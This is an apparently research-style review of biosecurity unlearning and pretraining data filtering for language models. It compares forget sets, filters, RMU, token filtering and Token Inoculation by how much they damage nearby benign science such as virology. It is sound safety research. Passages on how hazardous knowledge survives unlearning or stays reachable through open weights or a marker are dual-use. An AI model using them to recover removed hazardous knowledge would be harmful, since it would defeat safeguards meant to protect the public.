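The forget set matters as much as the retain set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four biosecurity forget sets, using WikiText as the retain set each time. The first was the WMDP papers. The second was a textbook written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which divided biosecurity into 10 subfields, listed topics for four levels of reader from elementary school to PhD, and wrote 4,000 short chapters. The third contained passages that GPT-4o-mini picked out of large public text collections, and the fourth was a list of facts it wrote about biosecurity.

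The table gives results for two unlearning methods on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Representation rerouting (RR) pushes the model's activations on forget texts away from their original direction.

| Forget set | RMU: WMDP biology | RMU: college biology | RR: WMDP biology | RR: college biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5% | 72.9% | 67.5% | 72.9% |
| WMDP papers | 30.9% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 69.7% |
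| Generated textbook | 30.9% | 66.0% | 31.8% | 56.7% |
| Passages from public text | 31.7% | 68.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Generated list of facts | 45.7% | 74.3% | 37.5% | 67.8% |

With RMU, the first three sets removed about the same amount of hazardous knowledge, and the expert-selected papers lowered college biology accuracy the most. With RR, the same papers lowered it the least, while the passages from public text reduced it to chance. MMLU has only 144 college biology questions, so gaps of a few points could be noise, but a gap of 45 points is too large to be noise. A developer therefore needs to consider the unlearning method when choosing a forget set.

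Zhu and colleagues present their textbook method as a way to avoid relying on experts, since a user only has to enter the name of a subject. But what counts as biosecurity then depends on GPT-4o-mini, and a textbook written partly for schoolchildren probably includes a lot of material that Li and colleagues class as green.

### Filtering with a blocklist and a classifier

Data filtering needs no retain set, because the model learns from whatever remains. But the filter must use little enough compute to run on an enormous collection. O'Brien and colleagues filtered 410 million web documents for the main phase of training and 89 million documents for a shorter final phase, which had a higher proportion of scientific papers and practice questions.

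Their filter had two stages. The first was a keyword blocklist. To build it, they had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP forget set and check that each term was relevant to biological risk by itself. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in the WMDP biology papers were in the forget set, which left 6,178 terms. The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of them. Many are ordinary biology terms, such as "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so the blocklist flags many harmless papers.

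The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain target knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on the WMDP papers and on versions rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, because hazardous knowledge on the web doesn't always look like a journal paper. They also used about 75,000 flagged web pages that a larger model had labelled. Running both stages on all the data would have added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

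They used the two stages in different combinations for their two main filters:

| Filter | Main phase | Share removed | Final phase | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist only | 8.42% | Blocklist only | 9.36% |
| Weak | Blocklist only | 8.42% | Blocklist, then classifier | 4.96% |

In the final phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged. O'Brien and colleagues then replaced the removed documents with others that the classifier had cleared. Otherwise, the filtered collection would have contained much less science than the original, and a drop in the model's biology scores could have reflected a general shortage of science.

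O'Brien and colleagues report a precision of 44% and a recall of 98% for the blocklist alone. Of every 100 documents it removes, 44 contain target knowledge and 56 are benign. It misses about one target document for every 44 it catches.

This probably understates the loss of benign documents in practice. About 36% of the documents in the test were target documents, far more than on the web, and precision falls when targets are rarer. The roughly 75,000 flagged web pages better reflect real conditions. The larger model judged that only 8,538 of them, or 11%, contained target knowledge. If the same share applies to the whole main phase, the blocklist removed roughly 35 million documents, of which about 30 million were benign. This estimate depends on a language model's labels, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filters' accuracy on the full training data.

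The classifier also made odd mistakes. The documents that the weak filter removed from the final phase included a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The filter also removed papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, which is a more serious loss for medicine.

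Many of these errors occurred because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. They set the classifier to reject a document if any part of it had more than about a 1% chance of containing target knowledge. That makes sense if a model can learn the target knowledge from even a few missed documents, while harmless facts usually appear in many places. It makes less sense for specialised science that appears in only a few papers. The filtered models' general test scores hardly changed, but general tests can miss the loss of such specialised knowledge.

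### Why the best-scoring classifier did not improve the filter

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They count six methods, which fall into five types:

| Type | How it judges a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
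| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, applies written rules (a "constitution"), which came in two versions | High |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well two models predict the document, one of them specialised in harmful text | High |
| FastText | Adds up learned scores for words and pairs of adjacent words | Low |
| Named-entity matching | Measures how densely names from a list of dangerous items appear | Lowest |

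Holdout loss is the least obvious of these. It compares the predictions of an ordinary model with those of a model specialised in harmful text, such as text about weapons. If the specialised model predicts a document much better than the ordinary one does, the document probably resembles the harmful text. Chen and colleagues specialised the model either by training it further or by putting harmful documents in its prompt.

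They had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless documents were answers to MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without refusal training. Chen and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

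F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and is low if either precision or recall is low. The prompted classifier did best, with 0.96, and the fine-tuned one came second, with 0.94.

The prompted classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so Chen and colleagues scanned the collection with the fine-tuned classifier and tried adding the prompted one as a second step. In models trained on the filtered data, the two-step filter slightly raised the score on hazardous questions, while the fine-tuned classifier alone lowered it. They therefore used the fine-tuned classifier alone as their final filter. Adding named-entity matching brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents.

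Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the prompted classifier's failure. Real training documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, and harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn from examples. The first reason seems especially convincing. Each test document answered a single question and was clearly harmful or harmless, but a real review article might contain one worrying paragraph among thirty harmless ones. A classifier that does very well on clear cases can still handle borderline documents like this badly.

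The comparison is also rather noisy. The unfiltered model scored only 33.7% on the hazardous questions, less than nine points above chance, so the filtered models' scores had little room to differ. The result shows that a gain of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic documents is a poor reason to choose one filter over another, and that developers need to train models on the filtered data to find out which filter works. It doesn't prove that prompted classifiers make bad filters in general.

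### Removing tokens instead of documents

These filters keep or discard whole documents, whereas Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any real weapons-related ability, so they used medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the related knowledge to keep.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because hardly anyone has marked up text word by word. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Language models described each feature and judged whether it was medical, and 600 medical features remained after a quality check. Rathi and Radford then labelled tokens in two steps:

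1. A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these features very strongly (at least four standard deviations above average).
2. A token next to a medical one also counts if it activates at least one of the features at all. This step repeats until no more tokens qualify.

The second step captures phrases. In "insert the catheter", only the last word is obviously medical, but the whole phrase conveys medical knowledge.

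This process is too slow for an entire training collection, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security, depending on what comes before and after it.

They tried two ways of filtering the tokens it flags. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens, but the training program ignores its errors in predicting them. The surrounding text stays coherent, but the model may still learn something from reading the tokens as context. With removal, the program also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. This prevents more learning but leaves gaps in the text.

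A made-up example shows the advantage of filtering tokens instead of whole documents. Suppose 50 of a paper's 1,000 tokens convey hazardous knowledge. A document filter that removes the paper also discards the 950 harmless tokens, so its precision is 5%. A token filter might remove 60 tokens, 45 of them hazardous, for a precision of 75%. The model could still learn from the other 940 tokens, though 5 of these would be hazardous.

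To test this, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. They measured the models' loss on medical and biology papers, where a higher loss means less knowledge. When the token filter and the document filter caused the same loss on medicine, the token filter caused less loss on biology. Matching the loss on medicine makes the comparison fair, because any filter can spare more biology by removing less medicine. The document classifier had the higher F1 score, 0.94 against the token classifier's 0.89, so this is another case in which the classifier with the higher score did not make the better filter, although the two scores measure different tasks.

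Glarou and Jaggi (2026) later got a less clear result in *DETER*, where they ran both kinds of filter on medicine as baselines for their own method. In their models with 521 million weights, document filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.37 and on biology questions by 0.40. Token filtering raised them by 2.61 and 0.72. The token filter removed more of both subjects, but the ratio of medicine to biology was about the same for both filters. Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the filters to remove equal amounts of medicine, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the advantage Rathi and Radford found.

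Token filtering may also be harder to apply to weapons knowledge than to medicine. Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, but whether a virology passage is benign or weapons-relevant often depends on what it enables someone to do. Rathi and Radford warn that sparse autoencoders from small models may lack suitable features for harder subjects. As a fallback, they trained a token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, and it worked almost as well. But random errors in the labels made filtering much less effective, and labels for dual-use virology would probably contain more errors than labels for medicine.

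Their classifier also looks for tokens about the target subject, which aren't necessarily the tokens that teach a model that subject. Some text may improve a model's ability in a subject without mentioning it, and any filter based on subject matter would miss that text.

### Predicting the damage in advance

Developers usually discover collateral damage only after they have removed knowledge from a model. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) try to predict this damage from the proposed forget set before any unlearning.

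They first measured how damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set separately from two open models using three methods: NPO; gradient ascent, which directly raises the model's loss on the forget texts; and UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate its own predictions after making the target words less likely. They compared each model's perplexity before and after unlearning.

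Damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on other passages about the same topic, and smallest on other topics. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. The other two methods did much less damage than gradient ascent, which is unusually crude.

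To compare forget sets fairly, Su and colleagues divide the damage to other knowledge by the amount of forgetting achieved:

damage ratio = log(perplexity increase on other texts) / log(perplexity increase on the forget set)

Both increases are multiples of the original perplexity. A ratio of 0 means that perplexity on the other texts did not change, and a ratio of 1 means that it rose by the same factor as on the target. For the averages above, the ratio is log 3.8 / log 5.2, or about 0.81, for texts on the same topic and about 0.54 for texts on other topics.

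Su and colleagues then trained standard statistical models to predict this ratio from 80 measurements of the texts, such as their length, their variety and how similar the two sets are. The best predictor was the distance between the average meanings of the two sets, which they calculated by converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content. Damage was lower when the sets were further apart. On a topic absent from their training data, the best of the statistical models explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage, depending on the language model and unlearning method. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from choosing the best of three statistical models after seeing the results. Su and colleagues also give conflicting figures for how well the predictions rank the risks. For gradient ascent, the rank correlation is 0.93 in one analysis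 and 0.54 in another.

The method is still unproven for hazardous biology. Su and colleagues tested it only on Wikipedia passages and did not include RMU. A biosecurity team would also learn little from the main finding, that damage is worst close to the target, because the virology it wants to protect is always close to the virology it wants to remove. The method could be more useful for choosing between forget sets on the same subject, such as the four that Zhu and colleagues compared. A developer would first have to run many trial removals to train the predictor, but could then reject the riskiest sets without unlearning each one.

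## Damage to nearby science from unlearning after training

In the PreUnlearn experiments on Wikipedia passages, unlearning did the most damage to knowledge close to its target. Ordinary virology is the benign subject closest to weapons-related biology. The most detailed evidence of how unlearning affects virology comes from tests of RMU, the method that Li and colleagues released with WMDP in 2024. Later studies still use RMU as a baseline.

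### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) alters a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. It trains the model with one loss that scrambles the activations on the forget set and another that keeps them nearly unchanged on the retain set.

The forget loss deals with the hazardous text:

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c × u‖²

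M_updated(t) is the list of activations that the model being trained produces for token t at one chosen layer. The vector u is a list of random numbers scaled to a length of 1, which the program draws once and keeps fixed. The number c sets the size of the target, and the squared double bars mean the squared distance between two lists. The loss is lowest when every hazardous token produces the same meaningless activations.

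The retain loss anchors everything else:

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

M_frozen(t) is what an unchanged copy of the original model produces for the same token, so this loss grows as the new model drifts from the original. RMU minimises the combined loss, L_forget + α × L_retain, where α sets how much preservation counts. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They changed weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, and trained for at most 500 batches of text.

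An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues then found that the forgetting came from making the activations larger, whatever their direction, and switched to a random direction. So the forget loss in effect disrupts the processing of anything that resembles the forget texts, not just particular dangerous facts, and only the retain loss limits how far the disruption spreads. Since the retain set was general Wikipedia text, it did little to protect virology.

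### What RMU did to virology and computer security

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP biology, the target, fell from 38.7 points above chance to 6.2, a loss of 84%. Its score on MMLU's benign virology questions fell proportionally more, from 27.4 points above chance to 0.9, a loss of 97%. College biology lost only 11%, and MMLU as a whole lost 3%.

Li and colleagues also tested two larger open models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, unlearning cybersecurity and biology at the same time. The table gives raw scores before and after RMU and, in brackets, the share of above-chance performance lost.

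| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 63.7% → 31.2% (84%) | 75.3% → 30.7% (89%) | 74.8% → 34.0% (82%) |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% → 25.9% (97%) | 57.2% → 22.3% (all) | 50.0% → 34.3% (63%) |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% → 63.2% (11%) | 88.9% → 84.0% (8%) | 82.6% → 81.3% (2%) |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 44.0% → 28.2% (83%) | 49.7% → 29.0% (84%) | 52.0% → 30.8% (79%) |
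| MMLU computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% (50%) | 84.0% → 46.0% (64%) | 80.0% → 58.0% (40%) |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% (4%) | 63.0% → 57.0% (16%) | 64.0% → 67.0% (none) |
| All of MMLU | 58.1% → 57.1% (3%) | 72.6% → 70.6% (4%) | 68.2% → 67.1% (3%) |

MMLU has only 166 virology questions, so a score on them has a standard error of more than three points. The gap between 97% and 84% on Zephyr could be noise, and the safer conclusion is that virology lost about as much as the target. Mixtral did better, keeping more than a third of its above-chance virology score, but it also kept slightly more of the target knowledge than the other two models.

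Unlearning damaged knowledge of computer security less than knowledge of virology in all three models. This may be because the cybersecurity forget set contained only detailed attack material, while the biology set contained whole papers, including their ordinary virology.

This damage barely changed overall MMLU scores. Virology makes up 166 of MMLU's 14,042 questions (1.2%), so if every question counts equally, Zephyr's 26.5-point fall in virology lowered its overall score by about 0.3 points.

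RMU was still a large improvement on earlier methods, and its damage was at least concentrated in the subjects next to the target. Li and colleagues tried three older methods on Zephyr, and all did far more general damage. LLMU, which raises the model's loss on the forget texts and trains it to give irrelevant answers, removed 11% of the above-chance score on WMDP biology, the target, and 55% of the score on virology. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, removed 35% on WMDP biology, 53% on virology and 50% on college biology. SCRUB, which trains the model to disagree with its original self on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere, removed 51%, 44% and 34% on the same three tests.

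The same pattern appeared outside weapons research. In one of Li and colleagues' practice tasks, Zephyr was supposed to unlearn international and professional law but keep jurisprudence, the theory of law. It lost 91% of its above-chance score on the target subjects, but it also lost 74% on jurisprudence, where its raw score fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Its overall MMLU score fell by about four points. When the target was physics, the mathematics score fell from 34.6% to 29.2%, losing more than half of its original 9.6-point margin above chance.

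### Answers in the model's own words

Multiple-choice questions can also miss damage because the model only has to produce a letter. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) asked for written answers. They took 200 texts from the WMDP biology papers, picked five keywords from each, and had a language model write a harmless question about every keyword. After a filter removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget texts, 105 of the 1,000 questions remained. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

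The original Zephyr-7B averaged 7.8 and never got the lowest grade. After Li and colleagues treated it with RMU, it averaged 4.5, and 45.7% of its answers got the lowest grade, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. Its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.4%. The treated model couldn't coherently explain, for example, how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. Li and colleagues suspect that RMU obscures knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes only three layers.

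Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for harmless questions that the treated model would fail. Of the 75 questions the researchers kept, 98.7% drew answers that got the lowest grade. This shows that many such failures exist, but not how often the treated model fails harmless questions in general, because the search selected for questions it would fail.

To repair this kind of damage, Ko and colleagues added the questions the model had failed to the retain set and unlearned again, using LLMU on a different forget set of harmful answers. The share of adjacent questions graded lowest fell from 38.5% to 8.1% after one round, rose to 65.2% after a second, and fell to 27.6% after a third. The search also found new failures each time. Training the finished model directly on the failed questions repaired most of the answers but brought back some harmful content. These experiments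 didn't use RMU or biology, so a well-chosen virology retain set might do better.

### Later unlearning methods

Many later papers report no scores on adjacent subjects, so they can't show whether newer methods do less damage there. *ICCU* (2026), for example, checks for collateral damage only with a pooled score over all 57 MMLU subjects. In biology, as in chemistry, Sadhu and colleagues report only overall MMLU. MANSU reduced Llama 3.1 8B's WMDP biology score from 76.3% to 43.0%, removing 65% of the above-chance score, and its MMLU score from 60.3% to 57.3%. The model also lost 47% on WMDP biology questions that MANSU was supposed to keep, so the method only moderately confined its effect even within one benchmark.

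A stable MMLU score can also mean that unlearning did nothing. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), RMU lowered Llama 3.1 8B's WMDP biology score from 69.8% to 32.9% and its MMLU score by two points. After RMU, the larger Qwen3-32B scored one point higher on MMLU, but its WMDP biology score also rose, from 81.5% to 83.0%. Damage figures are therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how much of the target knowledge the method removed.

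WMDP may encourage unlearning methods that do more damage. *SHRED* (2026) compared the benchmark's correct answers with the forget texts and concluded that a substantial share of the questions depend on knowledge from outside those texts. In biology, 92.9% of the answers shared at least one long keyword with the papers in the forget set, but many of the matches were coincidental. If this conclusion is right, a method that removed only what the papers contain would leave a fairly high WMDP score. To lower the score to chance, it would have to impair knowledge outside the forget set, including some ordinary biology.

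The most useful later figures on virology come from *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026), which used several unlearning methods as baselines for its own. On Qwen2.5-14B, RMU lowered WMDP biology from 79.2% to 22.9%, while a pooled score for biology, virology and non-science subjects fell only from 79.7% to 72.7%. The paper doesn't list RMU's virology score separately, but it does report the harmonic mean of the share of the target removed and the share of virology kept. That value, 0.688, implies that virology fell from 53.6% to about 36%, a loss of nearly two-thirds of the above-chance score, which is close to Mixtral's result in 2024.

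RMU's results were also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues ran every method three times with different random seeds. RMU's combined score hardly varied on Qwen2.5-14B, but on Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 0.455 with a standard deviation of 0.256. A single run on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how much damage RMU will do to another model.

### Protecting the benign directions

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Niccolò Ronchetti, tries to rule out the damage mathematically. The method starts with benign questions that resemble hazardous ones, such as how to check a security patch rather than how to exploit the flaw it fixes. It records the activations these questions produce and finds the directions that account for most of them, usually 95%. It then allows only weight changes at right angles to those directions.

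If the columns of V are the protected directions, the method multiplies every weight change ΔW by I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Any activation h that lies entirely within the protected directions can be written as Vk for some list of numbers k. Because VᵀV = I, the effect of the change on it is

ΔW(I − VVᵀ)Vk = ΔW(V − V)k = 0

The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the part of a benign activation that lies in those directions, and the directions depend on which benign questions the developer collected. Ronchetti applied the method to the last quarter of the layers, where the directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, leaving plenty of room for unlearning.

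The results are much weaker than the guarantee suggests. Ronchetti tested four models with 3 or 4 billion weights and reports that they kept at least 99.6% of their "boundary accuracy" on benign questions. But this measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is wrong. The hazard test was WMDP's cybersecurity section, and Ronchetti reports no separate scores for biology, virology or computer security.

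On Qwen3.5-4B, the version of the method that retrains the model cut the share of hazardous requests the model complied with from 22.5% to 3.9%. Its WMDP score fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the model refused more but lost almost no hazardous knowledge. On Granite-4.2-3B, the same version did remove knowledge, lowering WMDP from 38.4% to 28.1%, but MMLU also fell from 52.4% to 32.3%. Measured above chance, the model lost 77% of its WMDP score and 73% of its MMLU score. Ronchetti acknowledges that MMLU fell wherever WMDP fell substantially. He also didn't compare the method with RMU, so there is no evidence yet that it protects nearby science better.

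### Leaving the knowledge in place

Another way to limit collateral damage is to leave the hazardous knowledge in the weights and block its use. ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts), a 2024 method, uses a classifier to check whether a prompt concerns the forbidden topic. If it does, the system adds noise to the prompt before the model processes it. Other prompts pass through unchanged, so benign knowledge remains usable as long as the classifier recognises prompts about it as benign. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier and access the hazardous knowledge.

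Lee and colleagues' own method, Token Inoculation, builds the block into the model's training. It has two steps:

1. The model trains further on 5,000 of the WMDP biology papers, mixed with Wikipedia text. A program inserts a special marker before every sentence whose wording is closer to laboratory manipulation than to clinical medicine, which is about 40% of the sentences in those papers.
2. The model then learns to answer 2,000 hazardous questions when the marker comes before the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when it doesn't.

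The public version runs without the marker, so it should refuse. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Accuracy on virology fell from 53.6% to 48.2%, a much smaller drop than with RMU.

Lee and colleagues also asked the questions without answer options, so the scores need no correction for guessing. The refusal-training row is for a model that learned to refuse hazardous questions but never learned to answer them.

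| Method | WMDP biology correct | Virology correct | Virology refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Refusal training | 2.0% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 29.5% | 30.1% |

NPO removed nearly all the hazardous answers, but it also removed 84% of the correct virology answers, compared with 28% for RMU and 14% for Token Inoculation. The gap between RMU and Token Inoculation is about eight questions in a single run, so it is at most weak evidence of a real difference.

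Models treated with RMU and NPO also remained somewhat dangerous. They almost never refused a hazardous question and mostly answered wrongly, but a wrong answer can still contain usable details. Three language models checked each answer, and at least one found such details in 13.8% of RMU's answers and 16.9% of NPO's, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 45.0% for the original model.

Token Inoculation would be more disruptive for a biologist than its virology scores indicate. The treated model refused 30% of the benign virology questions. In a separate multiple-choice test in an ordinary chat format, its general biology score fell from 89.6% to 66.4%, and it refused a fifth of the biology questions, while its score on non-science subjects rose from 79.4% to 89.2%. Lee and colleagues' main result is that the model keeps 93% of its MMLU performance. That figure comes from a different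 format but averages the same three subject groups, so gains outside science can offset losses in biology.

One of their experiments suggests that keeping hazardous knowledge helps a model refuse hazardous questions without refusing benign ones. They varied the share of hazardous questions with correct answers in the second training step from 30% to 100%. Across 24 models, those that had kept more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation is moderate, but it makes sense that a model with more knowledge of a subject can better distinguish hazardous questions from benign ones.

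However, the hazardous knowledge stays fully intact. When the developer supplies the marker, the Qwen model scores 80.4% on WMDP biology, slightly higher than its original score. This could suit a company that serves vetted scientists and the public from the same model. It does not protect an open-weight model, and Lee and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who don't have the weights.

### Whether the benign questions were benign

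Most of these damage figures depend on the assumption that MMLU's virology questions test knowledge worth keeping, which O'Brien and colleagues doubted. If many of the questions test knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove, part of the drop in scores is intended.

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence of overlap. They plotted Qwen2.5-14B's activations for each question in two dimensions, and about 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the WMDP biology questions. But this measures similarity, and a harmless question about how a virus enters a cell would resemble a WMDP question because both are about viruses. None of these studies reports that biosecurity experts judged the virology questions one by one.

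As a rough estimate, suppose that all of the overlapping 43% of questions were legitimate targets, that RMU removed all knowledge of them, and that each model's above-chance score was spread evenly over the questions. Zephyr lost 97% of its virology score, so it would still have lost about 94% on the remaining, clearly benign questions. Mixtral lost 63%, so its loss on those questions would be only about 35%. The finding of severe damage therefore holds for Zephyr and Yi even under these generous assumptions, but the size of the damage to Mixtral depends on how many questions count as benign.

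Ko and colleagues' questions are safer evidence because their filter discarded any question that a text in the forget set could answer. The filter was probably too strict. They note that the WMDP papers contain a lot of harmless text, so a question as basic as what COVID-19 is would fail if one of the papers explained it. RMU still left the model unable to give a usable answer to nearly half of the 105 questions that passed.

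## Damage to nearby science from filtering the training data

Researchers can measure the damage from unlearning by testing the same model before and after. Filtering happens before training, so to measure its damage they have to train a second model from scratch on unfiltered data and compare the two. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that no such comparison model exists for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left animal and plant viruses out of the training data.

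Training an unfiltered twin to compare with a filtered model is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs under a computing contract worth $476,000, even though their models were far smaller than commercial ones. The best public evidence on language models comes from three experiments that included an unfiltered twin.

### A small drop from a low starting point

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and the other on data their classifier had cleared. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. If the filtered model did worse, a smaller amount of training text couldn't be the reason.

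One study measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP questions and tested whether filtering harmed other abilities, using MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, MMLU as a whole, mathematics, prose and code. At the filtering threshold the study highlights, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). None of the benign measures dropped significantly.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only accuracy above chance:

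(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model scored 30.8%, down from the original's 33.7%. That drop of 2.9 points is 9% of the original's score, but about 33% of its score above chance. Assuming that each model picks at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer, the original had learned about 12 answers in 100 and the filtered model about 8.

The drop is probably real. If ±0.4 is one standard error, the difference is about five times its own standard error. The size of the drop is less certain because the baseline is low, and the 95% interval for the 33% reduction would run from roughly 22% to 44%.

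A bigger problem is that a model with the knowledge to answer 12 questions in 100 has little hazardous knowledge to lose. The result can't show whether the same filter would remove a third of the hazardous knowledge from a model that scores 80%. It is also weak evidence that filtering spares advanced science, because a model this limited probably learned little advanced virology or toxicology even from unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues report the benign scores only relative to the unfiltered model, so it isn't clear how much benign chemistry and biology either model had learned.

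They also chose the threshold using these same tests, which probably makes the trade-off look slightly better than it would on new questions. When they made the filter too aggressive, the model mainly lost knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. The results for mathematics were noisy, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others. They therefore compared filters mainly by how much knowledge of chemistry and biology the model lost for a given reduction in hazardous knowledge. A developer who wanted to remove much more than a third of the hazardous knowledge would need a stricter threshold, which would damage knowledge of these two sciences first.

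### Filtering biology out of a larger model

O'Brien and colleagues used a more knowledgeable baseline. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, enough for the unfiltered one to score 52.8% on WMDP biology. Their strong filter lowered this to 39.9% and their weak filter to 41.2%. These scores include questions that models can answer from the options alone, so the two stricter versions of the test measure knowledge better.

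The scores below come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the research group EleutherAI released the models. The "extra-weak" filter uses the same classifier as the weak one but removes a document only if the classifier rates it more likely than not to contain target knowledge. The last row shows the unfiltered model after O'Brien and colleagues applied an unlearning method, circuit breaking with adversarial training.

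| Model | Documents removed (main phase, final phase) | WMDP biology without shortcut questions | WMDP biology with options hidden | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Extra-weak filter | 0.9%, 2.0% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| Weak filter | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, then unlearning | None | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

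The weak filter removed half of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice questions and 84% of it when the options were hidden, with almost no change in MMLU. On the multiple-choice version of WMDP biology, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues describe their best filters as bringing WMDP biology close to random chance, which is true only of the version with hidden options.

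They also checked whether the filtered model scored lower only because it had seen fewer exam questions. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap of nearly 10 points between them stayed the same, so the filtered model did know less.

Unlearning removed 87% of the multiple-choice score, more than either filter did. It also removed 11% of the above-chance MMLU score, compared with 9% for the strong filter. By these figures, filtering doesn't clearly do less damage to benign knowledge than a good unlearning method. Filtering's main advantage in this study was that the hazardous knowledge was harder to restore by retraining.

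Small differences in MMLU mean little here, because the unfiltered model scores 44.9% in one of the paper's tables and 45.7% in another. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points is larger, and biology alone probably can't account for it. High-school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics together make up 720 of MMLU's 14,042 questions. If the filter had lowered scores on all four from 50% to the 25% expected from guessing, the overall score would have fallen by only 1.3 points. The rest of the loss may come from other medical subjects or from random variation between training runs.

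With the weak filter, the model averaged 57.9% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% without filtering, but this is poor evidence that filtering helps. Nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and LAMBADA scores can change a lot with the final mix of training data. EleutherAI lists a LAMBADA score of 63.0% for the unfiltered model before the final phase of training and 47.1% after it.

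### The biology that the test left out

O'Brien and colleagues checked for damage to benign biology using MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They plot the scores in a bar chart without giving the numbers, and they describe the filters' effects on general abilities as minor. The two subjects have only 454 questions in total, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and a loss of a few points would be hard to detect.

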